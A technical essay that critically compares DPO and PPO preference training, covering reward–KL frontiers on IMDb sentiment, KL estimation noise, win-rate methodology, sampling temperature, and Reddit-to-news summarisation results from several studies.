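A policy can get a higher reward just by moving further from the reference policy. If one method reaches a reward of 0.90 at a KL divergence of 4 nats and another reaches 0.92 at 10 nats, the second isn't clearly better. The classifier measures only sentiment, so a higher reward can come with losses in fluency, variety, relevance to the prompt and other qualities. The KL divergence is a rough measure of those losses.

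Researchers therefore plot each checkpoint's reward against its divergence and compare methods at equal divergence. The upper edge of a method's points is its reward–KL frontier. Each method should have a similar number of checkpoints, because a method with more checkpoints has more chances of a lucky score.

The best possible frontier consists of the optimal policies for every value of β. Its slope at each point equals β, because at the optimum the reward gained from slightly more divergence equals the added penalty. The curve is steep near the reference policy and flattens as the reward approaches its maximum. An error of 0.1 nats on the steep part can therefore change which method appears to be ahead, while an error of a whole nat on the flat part may not matter.

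### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the exact KL divergence between two language models would require summing over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. They sample a response from the policy and subtract its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. A response with log-probabilities of −60 under the policy and −65 under the reference contributes 5 nats, while one with −62 and −60 contributes −2. The average over many responses is an unbiased estimate, although a small sample can give a negative value, which is impossible for the true divergence.

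Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the noise on this task. They trained a GPT-2 model with DPO and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, which gave a divergence of 6.76 nats. They also calculated how much estimates from fewer samples would vary. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each estimate.

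| | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact divergence at each token, summed | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Log-ratio with a common correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

With 512 prompts, the simple average is accurate to about 2% even with one response per prompt. But if the average over 512 responses has a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, a single response has one of about 3.6 nats, and an average over 20 responses would have one of about 0.8 nats. These figures are for a fixed set of prompts, and a new set would add more variation.

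The estimator in the second row still samples responses, but at each position it calculates the divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions. This removes the noise from the random choice of token at that position. The estimator cuts the variance by about half, can never be negative and adds little computation, because the models already output these probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues describe their measure as the sum of the divergences at each token, which could refer to this estimator or to the simple log-ratio.

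The correction in the third row is common in RLHF software. It adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x) - 1$ to each log-ratio, which makes every term non-negative and should average zero. The estimate becomes unreliable when the reference often gives responses that the trained policy almost never does. If one such response appears in the sample with a log-ratio of −10, the correction adds about 22,000, which raises the average over 512 responses by 43 nats. A sample with none of these responses gives an estimate that is too low by up to 1 nat. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias they found to numerical instability in this ratio.

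The log-probabilities must also come from the distribution that produced the samples. If the policy samples at a temperature of 0.8, for example, the calculation has to use that temperature too.

Noise in the divergence estimate can also harm training. Amini and colleagues trained models with an improved version of REINFORCE, using either the simple log-ratio or the exact per-token divergence to calculate the gradient of the KL penalty. Over five runs each, the log-ratio version gave widely varying rewards and divergences, while the per-token version did well every time. They then trained 18 models with each version, using β values between 0.01 and 0.1. Per-token models made up 76% of the points on the combined frontier and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats.

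PPO's usual penalty is also a sampled log-ratio, so some of DPO's lead on this plot could come from noise in that penalty, which is fixable. However, Amini and colleagues did not test PPO itself.

### How much divergence the task requires

A simplified version of the task shows how little a very good policy needs to diverge from the reference policy. In this version, the reward is 1 for a positive continuation and 0 for a negative one, and half of the reference policy's continuations are positive. That proportion is a reasonable assumption because half of the labelled IMDb reviews are positive.

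The cheapest way to make a share $q$ of the continuations positive is to multiply the probability of every positive continuation by one factor and that of every negative continuation by another. The KL divergence is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.5}$$

For 95% positive, this is 0.95 × log 1.9 + 0.05 × log 0.1, or 0.49 nats. For 100%, it is log 2, or 0.69 nats, because each positive continuation has become twice as probable.

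Best-of-n does well here too. Best-of-4 gives a negative continuation only if all four samples are negative, so 93.75% of its outputs are positive. Its divergence is at most 0.64 nats, by the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is not exact, although many papers treat it as if it were. One of the paper's examples is this same even split, for which the true divergence of best-of-4 is 0.46 nats. For best-of-128, the formula gives 3.86 nats, but the true value cannot exceed 0.69.

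| | Positive continuations | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy | 75% | 0.13 |
| Ideal policy | 90% | 0.37 |
| Best-of-4 | 93.75% | 0.46 (upper bound 0.64) |
| Ideal policy | 95% | 0.49 |
| Ideal policy | 100% | 0.69 |

PPO's target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats are far higher than any of these. An ideal policy could make every continuation positive with 3 nats even if only 5% of the reference policy's continuations were positive, and with 12 nats even if only one in 163,000 were.

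The real task requires somewhat more divergence than the example, partly because prompts differ. If half of the prompts initially lead to positive continuations 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, half of all continuations are already positive, but a fully positive policy still requires an average divergence of 1.20 nats.

The classifier's score is also graded, so two positive reviews might score 0.60 and 0.99. A policy that favours the second has to diverge further from the reference model than one that treats them alike. Best-of-n likewise picks the highest score even when several samples are clearly positive. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when the samples all have different scores and each possible response is very improbable, as is typical of texts with dozens of tokens. On the real task, best-of-4 therefore has a divergence close to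 0.64 nats, some of which comes from choosing between reviews that are already positive.

A neural network will also fall somewhat short of the ideal, because it would have to estimate accurately at every token how likely the finished review is to be positive. These complications make the example approximate, but they seem unlikely to raise the required divergence to 9 or 12 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues showed how to estimate the ideal frontier for a graded reward. They sampled many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that the weighted sample approximates the optimal policy. The number of samples needed per prompt grows roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 20 at 3 nats, 400 at 6 nats and 160,000 at 12 nats. The method is therefore practical in the KL range that matters most on this task.

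After training on 2 million continuations, their PPO policies were still well below this ideal curve, but longer training largely closed the gap. PPO can therefore get close to the best possible result on a sentiment task, though it may take a long time. Rafailov and colleagues trained until convergence but did not report how many continuations that took or plot an ideal curve. Their results show that DPO did better than PPO, but not how close either came to the best possible policy.

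### Whether the comparison was fair

The experiment has several strengths. Every method started from the same SFT model, the reward model was the same size as the policy, PPO-GT had the true reward, and the evaluation measured both true reward and divergence. The test also takes little compute. In a later study with the same base model, one run of training and evaluation took about 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, so there is little reason not to train with many seeds.

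The main weakness of the comparison is that DPO used a fixed β in each run, while PPO used a target divergence. To reach a target, a trainer lowers β when the divergence is too small and raises it when the divergence is too large. In the simplified example, moving beyond 0.69 nats adds no reward, so a trainer with a target of 3 nats would keep lowering β until the policy drifted that far.

PPO's points below 3 nats therefore probably come from checkpoints taken before training towards a target had finished. DPO's sweep included β values of 1 and 5, which keep the policy much closer to the reference, so some of its low-divergence points could come from finished runs. PPO runs with targets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 nats would make the comparison fairer.

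DPO also had nearly ideal data. Its reference policy was the same SFT model that generated the completions, so the pairs covered the responses DPO was most likely to generate at the start of training. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation and dialogue experiments, the pairs came from other models. PPO generates its own responses during training, so good coverage in the pairs helps it less, though it still helps the learned reward model.

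The labels contained no noise either, because the classifier always gives the same completion the same score, unlike the human labellers in the other two tasks. Clean labels help both DPO and the learned reward model, so they don't obviously favour DPO over ordinary PPO, but they hide any difference in how well the two methods handle labelling errors. Randomly reversing a quarter of the labels and running both methods again would test for such a difference.

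A less obvious drawback of noise-free labels is that they rank even nearly equal completions with complete certainty. If half of the completions are positive, about half of the pairs contain two positive or two negative completions. In such a pair, the label may rank a score of 0.981 above one of 0.980, although the difference hardly affects the average reward. DPO trains only on the order, so it may diverge further from the reference model to separate completions that are almost equally good.

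The task is also short, and its reward is easy to learn. Sentiment often depends on a few words, and the SFT model already writes plenty of positive reviews. These conditions don't invalidate DPO's win, but they suit a method trained on fixed pairs.

### Later comparisons with PPO

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) gave PPO the true reward and fixed penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 instead of target divergences. It compared PPO with versions of DPO that used several kinds of divergence, all with β at 0.1. The DPO versions still had better frontiers, so the use of target divergences is unlikely to explain all of DPO's lead.

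The same study found that, for three of the divergences, PPO worked better with the penalty added to the loss than with it subtracted from the reward. These penalties fluctuated more than the usual KL penalty, so including them in the reward made the value model harder to train.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found that whether DPO or PPO did better depended on how they measured success. They trained GPT-2 models with several methods and plotted divergence against the average classifier score and against the win rate, which is how often a policy's continuation scored higher than one from the reference model. Their own method, vBoN, trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, and BoNBoN has the same aim. The table gives each method's share of the points on the combined frontier.

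| | Frontier for win rate | Frontier for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

A likely reason is that DPO is trained only on which continuation scored higher, which is also all the win rate measures, whereas PPO maximises the average score. Raising a continuation's score from 0.98 to 0.99 can turn a loss into a win, but it adds just 0.01 to the average.

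These shares don't measure the size of a lead, since a method that is 0.001 behind at every divergence would have no points on the frontier. PPO also ran with a library's default settings, so it was not a well-tuned baseline. However, vBoN also uses PPO as its optimiser, with a reward based on how a continuation ranks among the reference policy's outputs. vBoN had the most points on both frontiers, so the algorithm alone probably doesn't explain PPO's poor results elsewhere.

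*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared PPO and DPO with a new method, EXO. It argues that DPO and RLHF minimise different divergences between the policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Given enough samples, a generalised DPO loss minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which heavily penalises a policy for missing any response that is likely under $\pi^*$. The RLHF objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which penalises a policy for giving responses that are unlikely under $\pi^*$. Both have the same solution if the model can represent $\pi^*$, but if it can't, DPO may spread probability too widely.

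The experiment partly supports this argument. EXO had a better frontier than DPO when both learned from pairs, and a better one than DPO and PPO when all three used a reward model. DPO improved when it learned from four scored responses per prompt, but its frontier was worse with eight than with four. However, EXO was the study's own method, and a weaker result for DPO in one set-up doesn't show that forward KL was the cause.

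*Cal-DPO* (2024) also compared its new method with PPO and DPO on film reviews, and the new method had the highest reward. The paper reported GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to that model, instead of KL divergence. Perplexity can reveal incoherent text, but it doesn't measure how far a policy has moved from its own reference model, so the results can't be plotted on a reward–KL frontier.

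### Variation in DPO's own results

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) does not include PPO, but it reports confidence intervals for both reward and divergence. Its method, ODPO, requires a larger gap between the two responses' implicit rewards when their classifier scores differ more. The table shows results on 256 test prompts with β fixed at 0.5, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

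| Preference pairs | DPO divergence | DPO reward | ODPO divergence | ODPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 (0.37–0.40) | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 0.35 (0.32–0.39) | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) |
| 7,500 | 4.13 (3.42–5.27) | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 3.09 (2.43–4.04) | 0.87 (0.87–0.88) |
| 10,000 | 32.32 (27.57–36.68) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 18.73 (12.15–29.65) | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |

Doubling the number of pairs increased DPO's divergence more than 80-fold at the same β. A study that matches two methods by β alone could therefore compare policies at very different distances from the reference. The last 2,500 pairs raised DPO's reward by only 0.03 while adding 28 nats of divergence.

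DPO seems to have fallen well short of the ideal even with 5,000 pairs. In the simplified example, 0.39 nats is enough to raise positive continuations from 50% to 91%, whereas DPO's reward was 0.72. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the real score is graded and the starting reward may not have been 0.5.

ODPO achieved higher reward at all three sizes, with no overlap between the reward intervals. Its advantage in divergence is less certain because those intervals overlap at every size. ODPO also used information that DPO did not, namely the size of each difference in score. In the main sweep, Amini and colleagues sampled from each trained model with two random seeds. This measures the variation from sampling, but not how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

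### Recent uses of the task

Recent studies mostly use film reviews to compare variants of DPO or to test other steering methods. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applied a divergence constraint at each token and reported a better reward-divergence frontier than DPO's. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) used the 2023 set-up to study which pairs are most worth labelling, with only 175 comparisons in each dataset. It plotted only the final checkpoint of each run, which avoids mixing finished and unfinished policies.

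*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) moved the task to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. It trained with a reward model based on one sentiment classifier and evaluated with another. This is closer to ordinary RLHF, where the training reward only approximates what people care about.

Scores from different studies often cannot be compared, even when the task is labelled IMDb sentiment in all of them. For example, *PITA* (2025) used much longer prompts and an unbounded score, and *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) measured divergence per token.

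| | Reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Classifier score | Per response |
| *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* | Log-odds of positive sentiment | Per response |
| *PITA* | Classifier's raw output for positive sentiment | Per token |
| *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* | Score with fixed upper and lower limits | Per token |

The choice of reward changes the shape of the frontier. If the reward is the probability that a review is positive, it can't exceed 1, so the curve flattens once nearly every review is clearly positive. With log-odds, which have no upper limit, a policy can keep increasing its reward by making positive reviews more extreme.

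It matters just as much whether divergence is given per token or per response. The DPO model in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* had a reward of 0.860 at 0.018 nats per token, which would be about 0.9 nats for a 50-token response and 3.7 nats for a 200-token one. In one setting, adding a controller to the model's internal activations raised the reward to 0.941 but also raised the divergence to 0.028 nats per token. The study rightly avoids ranking its controllers on points like these, because the points differ in divergence.

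None of these recent studies repeats the 2023 comparison with a carefully tuned PPO baseline. Such a test would need only modest hardware. It should use low target divergences or a wide range of fixed β values, train PPO for much longer, use the exact per-token penalty and include an estimate of the ideal frontier. Until someone runs it, DPO's lead over PPO-GT is good evidence about the 2023 PPO runs but weaker evidence about PPO in general.

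### What a lead on sentiment predicts

A method that leads on this task is most likely to keep its lead on similar changes of tone or style, where the starting model already gives many good responses and the labels are consistent. Other tasks can behave differently. Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO models trained only on human labels of the original model's outputs with PPO models whose labels people kept updating as the policy improved. For sentiment, people preferred the two models equally often. For Reddit summaries, they preferred the model with updated labels on 64% of posts, although the difference may partly reflect variation between training runs.

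The sentiment task also needed little data. A model trained on 5,000 human-labelled comparisons did about as well as one trained on 20,000, beating it 48% of the time. DPO's reliance on fixed pairs from the SFT model therefore limits it only slightly on sentiment, but could limit it more on summarisation.

Even for sentiment, the classifier's score is the "true" reward only by definition. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the more positive and happy continuation, and the participants preferred a model trained on human labels to one trained on a review classifier in 77% of cases. The classifier-based test measures how well a method optimises a given score, not whether people would like the results. PPO-GT is also trained and scored on the same reward, so its results can't show how a policy might exploit errors in a learned reward, which is a greater danger in summarisation and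 dialogue.

The share of good responses from the starting model is a rough guide to how far a result will transfer. When half are good, four samples include both a good and a bad response for 87.5% of prompts, so the pairs contain plenty of useful information. An ideal policy that gives only good responses diverges from the starting model by 0.69 nats. When 1% are good, as may happen with difficult programming problems, four samples include both kinds for only 4% of prompts, and the divergence rises to 4.6 nats. DPO would have few useful pairs to learn from unless they came from another source, while PPO could keep sampling and learn from each success. A lead for DPO on film reviews is therefore weak evidence of which method would do better on such problems.

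## Summarisation and dialogue: reference answers, starting models and sampling temperature

Summarisation and dialogue have no true reward, so researchers compare methods by win rate. A win rate depends on the comparison response and how researchers sample from the model, as well as the training.

### Why ROUGE is a poor guide

ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, so it needs no judge, but it can miss the meaning. If the reference is "my sister lied to my boss", the summary "my boss lied to my sister" uses the same words and gets a perfect single-word score. "My sibling deceived my manager" has the right meaning but scores much lower because it shares only the word "my".

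ROUGE also measures similarity to the reference, so it can't show that a summary is better than the reference. This matters most after preference training, when many summaries are better. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance, while their reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. When they used ROUGE to pick the best of several samples, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. ROUGE may still help detect a badly broken model, but it is no use for ranking DPO against PPO.

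### Choosing the comparison response

Model summaries of Reddit posts are usually compared with the summary written by the post's author, which is often mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave the top mark, 7 out of 7, to 23% of these reference summaries and to 45% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model. A win rate above 50% therefore means that a model writes better summaries than ordinary forum users do. Some of the PPO models' advantage comes from writing longer summaries than the references. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate by about 5 points, to roughly 65% for the largest model.

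In dialogue, a model's answer is usually compared with the preferred response in the dataset, which is only the better of two machine-written answers. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, the user asks for 7 plus 2 and the preferred response is "11". GPT-4 chose "11" over the DPO model's answer, which gave nine but followed it with a long explanation of an invented arithmetic method.

A comparison response that is far too strong or too weak makes differences between models harder to see. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the shared comparison on a benchmark of 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. The ranking with o3 as the comparison had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking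 from comparing every pair of models, while the correlation with a mid-ranking model as the comparison was 0.96. The choice of comparison model mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

For studies of two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair directly. With three models, this takes no more judgements than comparing each one with an outside reference. A study of DPO and PPO can therefore include their shared SFT model as the third and measure how much each method improved on it.

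### Two win rates are not a head-to-head result

Suppose that models A and B each summarise 100 posts. A judge compares their summaries with the Reddit authors' own and then with each other:

| Posts | A against the reference | B against the reference | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A wins | B wins | A better on 22, B on 28 |
| 11 | A wins | B loses | A better on all 11 |
| 7 | A loses | B wins | B better on all 7 |
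| 32 | A loses | B loses | A better on 12, B on 20 |

A beats the reference on 61 posts and B on 57, but B beats A by 55 to 45. These results are possible even if the judge ranks the three summaries of each post consistently. A's higher win rate against the reference comes entirely from the 18 posts on which only one model beats the reference. On the other 82, comparing with the reference doesn't show which model did better.

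Real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval benchmark prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it happened on 4% of prompts for three models of clearly different quality and on 8.5% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on more than 20% in both cases. Averaging over prompts removed the cycles between models, but the ranking still changed with the choice of baseline. For GPT-4 Turbo, the 8.5% figure is more relevant to comparing DPO with PPO, because models trained from the same starting point are often close in quality.

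### The 2023 Reddit experiment

DPO and PPO both started from a GPT-J model that other developers had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The preference pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues describe the summaries in them as samples from a different but similarly trained SFT model, although the collection also includes summaries by the Reddit posters and samples from models already trained with feedback. None of the responses DPO trained on therefore came from its reference policy, which makes this a harder test for DPO than the film reviews.

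For summarisation, *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* uses a β of 0.5 for DPO instead of its usual 0.1, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64. It reports that β was not meaningfully tuned, so DPO might have done better still. It gives no PPO settings for this task, which makes the baseline hard to assess.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of test posts with the ones the Reddit posters wrote. At a sampling temperature of 0, where PPO did best, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-n sampling's. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries hardly improved on the SFT model.

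If the Bradley–Terry model held for whole models, these figures would imply that DPO should beat PPO 54% of the time, because DPO's odds of beating the reference (61/39) are 1.18 times PPO's (57/43). Rafailov and colleagues also compared the two directly, with DPO at a temperature of 0.25 and PPO at 0. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time and human judges 58%, so the direct and indirect comparisons agree here.

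However, the PPO model was probably not very strong. People preferred it at temperature 0 to the SFT model it started from, sampled at 0.25, 57% of the time, a lead about the same as DPO's lead over PPO. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had earlier preferred summaries from a PPO model of only 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time. Huang and colleagues' best 6.9B PPO model later won nearly 80% of such comparisons with GPT-3.5 as the judge. These results suggest that the 6B model in the 2023 PPO run could have done better, but they don't prove it, because different judges can give quite different win rates.

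### How temperature changes the policy

A sampler with temperature T raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own distribution. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always chooses the most likely one.

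Small changes in the probabilities at each token add up over a summary. Suppose that at every position one good token has a probability of 98% and 20 bad ones share the remaining 2% equally. At a temperature of 1, about 55% of 40-token summaries contain at least one bad token. At 0.5, fewer than one in a thousand do. But low temperatures can make summaries repetitive. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' examples, PPO's summary at a temperature of 0 twice includes the question of what the writer can do to make their parents happy after university.

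Preference training optimises the distribution at a temperature of 1, because the reward and KL divergence in the objective are normally averages over unmodified samples. Evaluating at any other temperature means evaluating a different policy. If a sampler could apply the temperature to whole responses, the optimal policy from the shared objective would become

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/T}\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta T)}$$

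Halving the temperature would then have the same effect on the reward term as halving β, while also sharpening the reference policy. Samplers apply temperature token by token, so the match is only approximate, but lowering the temperature can partly compensate for a β that was too high in training. It may also help one method more than the other.

In the 2023 experiment, DPO's win rate fell much less than PPO's as the temperature rose. At high temperatures, PPO could do as badly as GPT-J without any fine-tuning. Human judges also found PPO worse at a higher temperature, preferring summaries sampled at a temperature of 1 to those sampled from the same model at 0 only 17% of the time. Changing the temperature made a much bigger difference than switching from PPO to DPO.

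PPO's poor results at a temperature of 1 are surprising, because PPO normally trains on samples at that temperature. The training may have been too weak, or the reward model may have failed to penalise small errors that GPT-4 and the human judges marked down. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes models trained with RLHF as having low-entropy output, meaning they concentrate their probability on a few likely responses. Such a model's output should change little with temperature, but the 2023 PPO model evidently still gave a good deal of probability to poor summaries.

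Testing only at a temperature of 1 would have shown a large lead for DPO, while testing only at 0 would have shown a lead of 4 points. Researchers should therefore plot each method's win rate across the whole temperature range. For the headline comparison, they can choose the best temperature for each method on validation prompts, then compare the two methods directly on new prompts. Using the same temperature for both isn't necessarily fairer, since it may suit one method better.

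The right temperature range also depends on the use. Stiennon and colleagues chose a temperature of 0 after a sweep showed that very low temperatures worked best for Reddit summaries. A writing assistant that offers several drafts needs a higher temperature, because at 0 all the drafts would be identical. DPO's steadiness across temperatures would be an advantage there.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

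Rafailov and colleagues then gave the same two models news articles from CNN/DailyMail, with no further training. GPT-4 compared the summaries with the ones supplied in the dataset:

| | Reddit, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO's lead grew from 4 percentage points on Reddit to 10 on news. By the same Bradley–Terry calculation, the news win rates of 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO imply that DPO would win about 62% of direct comparisons. PPO's extra unlabelled Reddit posts evidently did not give it an advantage on news. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, which is a fair reading of results from one pair of models.

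The drops from 61% to 36% and from 57% to 26% don't measure how much the summaries got worse, because the references changed too. News summaries are also much longer than Reddit ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that their Reddit-trained models wrote news summaries about half as long as those from models trained on news. Because the lengths overlapped so little, they had labellers rate each summary on a 7-point scale instead of comparing pairs. At similar lengths, their PPO model nearly matched a model trained on news. If DPO wrote longer news summaries than PPO in the 2023 test, length could account for part of its lead, so such tests should report summary lengths.

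### Dialogue, with best-of-128 in place of PPO

There was no standard SFT model for dialogue, so Rafailov and colleagues started DPO from a Pythia-2.8B model they had fine-tuned themselves. They used GPT-4 to compare the DPO model's answers to single queries with the preferred responses in the test data. DPO was the only method that beat those responses without much extra computation for each answer.

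The downloaded PPO model, which has 6 billion parameters judging by its name, never beat the base Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no preference training. A bad training run or an unsuitable prompt format is a more likely explanation than a limit of PPO itself.

Rafailov and colleagues chose best-of-128 sampling from their fine-tuned Pythia as a proxy for PPO because both methods optimise the same reward. The results improved little beyond 64 to 128 samples, which suggests that optimising the reward further would have helped little. DPO matched or beat best-of-128 when each used its best temperature.

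This result shows that DPO learned about as much from the preference pairs as a separate reward model could deliver by picking the best of many sampled answers. DPO also needs far less computation per query, since it generates one answer instead of 128. Best-of-n involves no reinforcement learning, so a failed PPO run can't have affected the comparison.

But best-of-128 can't show how well PPO would have done. It only chooses among answers that the starting model already gives. If the starting model gives an excellent answer once in a thousand samples, best-of-128 finds it for only 12% of queries, whereas PPO could make it common. PPO can also raise the reward further. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-128 gains about 2.6 standard deviations, while a policy that moves 10 nats from the reference could gain up to 4.5. The extra reward might reflect better answers or merely errors in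 the reward model that the policy exploits. But a bad PPO run could easily do worse than best-of-128, so the proxy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on PPO's performance.

The proxy also can't show how PPO responds to temperature, because at a temperature of 0 all 128 answers are the same and choosing the best one has no effect. When Xu, Fu and colleagues later trained with PPO itself on Anthropic's dialogues, it outperformed DPO.

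### The news test with newer models

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras repeated the move from Reddit to news with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They ran supervised fine-tuning and preference training on the pretrained models, then used GPT-5-nano to compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries. The table gives win rates for Llama when both training stages used only Reddit data.

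| | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 44.97% | 15.96% |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% |
| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% |

DPO had by far the highest win rate on Reddit, but DPO, GRPO and PPO were within 2 points of each other on news. PPO raised the SFT model's win rate by almost 24 points on news but lowered it by 15 on Reddit.

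Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods over-specialise in the training domain, focusing on the gap between the Reddit and news win rates, which is 32 points for DPO, 4 for GRPO and −15 for PPO. The gap is a poor measure of over-specialisation because a model can shrink it just by getting worse on Reddit. DPO's news summaries won about as often as those of the two online methods, so its larger gap comes from doing much better on Reddit. The two win rates also use different references, as in the 2023 test.

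On news, changing DPO's starting model affected results more than switching between DPO, GRPO and PPO did. Every row below shows Llama trained with DPO on the same Reddit preference pairs, and only the supervised fine-tuning before DPO differs.

| Supervised fine-tuning before DPO | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.17% | 38.29% |
| News | 67.83% | 56.82% |
| Reddit | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| News, then Reddit | 91.88% | 65.56% |
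| Reddit and news mixed | 87.72% | 68.50% |

DPO's win rate on news varied by 30 points. On Reddit, its win rate was much lower when the model had been fine-tuned only on news summaries, and further fine-tuning on Reddit summaries before DPO raised it by 24 points. This fits the usual advice to start DPO from a model whose responses resemble those in the preference pairs. If a comparison gave DPO and PPO different starting models, either method could come out ahead.

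### A property of PPO or a failed run?

A successful PPO run on Reddit preferences should not leave the model 15 points worse at summarising Reddit posts. Either the optimisation went wrong, or the reward model's judgements of summary quality differed greatly from GPT-5-nano's. Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute the drop to PPO's known instability, saying that the model lost some of what it had learned about Reddit.

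Their PPO settings differ considerably from those Stiennon and colleagues used on the same task:

| | Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7B | Karouzos and colleagues, 7–8B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 |
| KL coefficient, β | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Discount, γ | 1 | 0.99 |
| λ for advantage estimates | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The last two settings control how PPO divides credit for a summary among its tokens. The reward model gives a score only at the end, and the direct effect of that score on a token's advantage is multiplied by γλ for each later token. For the first token of a 50-token summary, the total multiplier is 0.95⁴⁹, or about 0.08, with the older settings and 0.891⁴⁹, or about 0.0035, with the newer ones. The newer runs therefore relied far more on the value model, which is often the least reliable part of PPO.

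A discount below 1 also makes PPO sensitive to where zero falls on the reward scale. A negative score counts for less the later it arrives, so a policy that receives negative scores can increase its return by writing longer summaries. Longer summaries might do badly on Reddit, where the references are short, and well on news, where they are longer. This would explain PPO's odd combination of results. Anyone with the outputs could check it by counting tokens.

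Other evidence points more clearly to unstable training. Karouzos and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO on Reddit preferences from three SFT versions of Llama, which differed in the data used for fine-tuning. These are the win rates on Reddit:

| Data for supervised fine-tuning | SFT | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 59.57% | 44.30% | 62.57% |
| Reddit and news mixed | 61.56% | 62.50% | 67.94% |
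| News | 66.20% | 45.10% | 60.10% |

PPO lowered the win rate by 15 points with one starting model and 21 with another, but raised it by 1 point with the third, the mixed model. If PPO had a general tendency to forget its training domain, it is not obvious why the mixed model would be unaffected.

The OLMo results are stranger, because four PPO models ended with win rates of 46% to 48% on Reddit although their SFT models had ranged from 40% to 75%. The model that started at 75% lost almost 28 points. In a separate safety test, two of the OLMo PPO models scored within 1.4 points of the pretrained model, as if the fine-tuning in between had had almost no effect. This pattern could come from a software fault, such as loading the wrong weights. A simple check is to evaluate the PPO model before its first update, when it should score the same as the SFT model.

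GRPO used the same learning rate and batch size as PPO and also learned from a reward model. Starting from the Reddit SFT model, it gained 3 points on Reddit and 23 on news. GRPO has no value model, so PPO's value model is a plausible cause of its worse results. GRPO also trailed DPO by 27 points on Reddit, but the tuning was unequal because DPO's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, ten times as high as GRPO's. All the methods trained small adapter matrices instead of the full model, which usually requires a higher learning rate.

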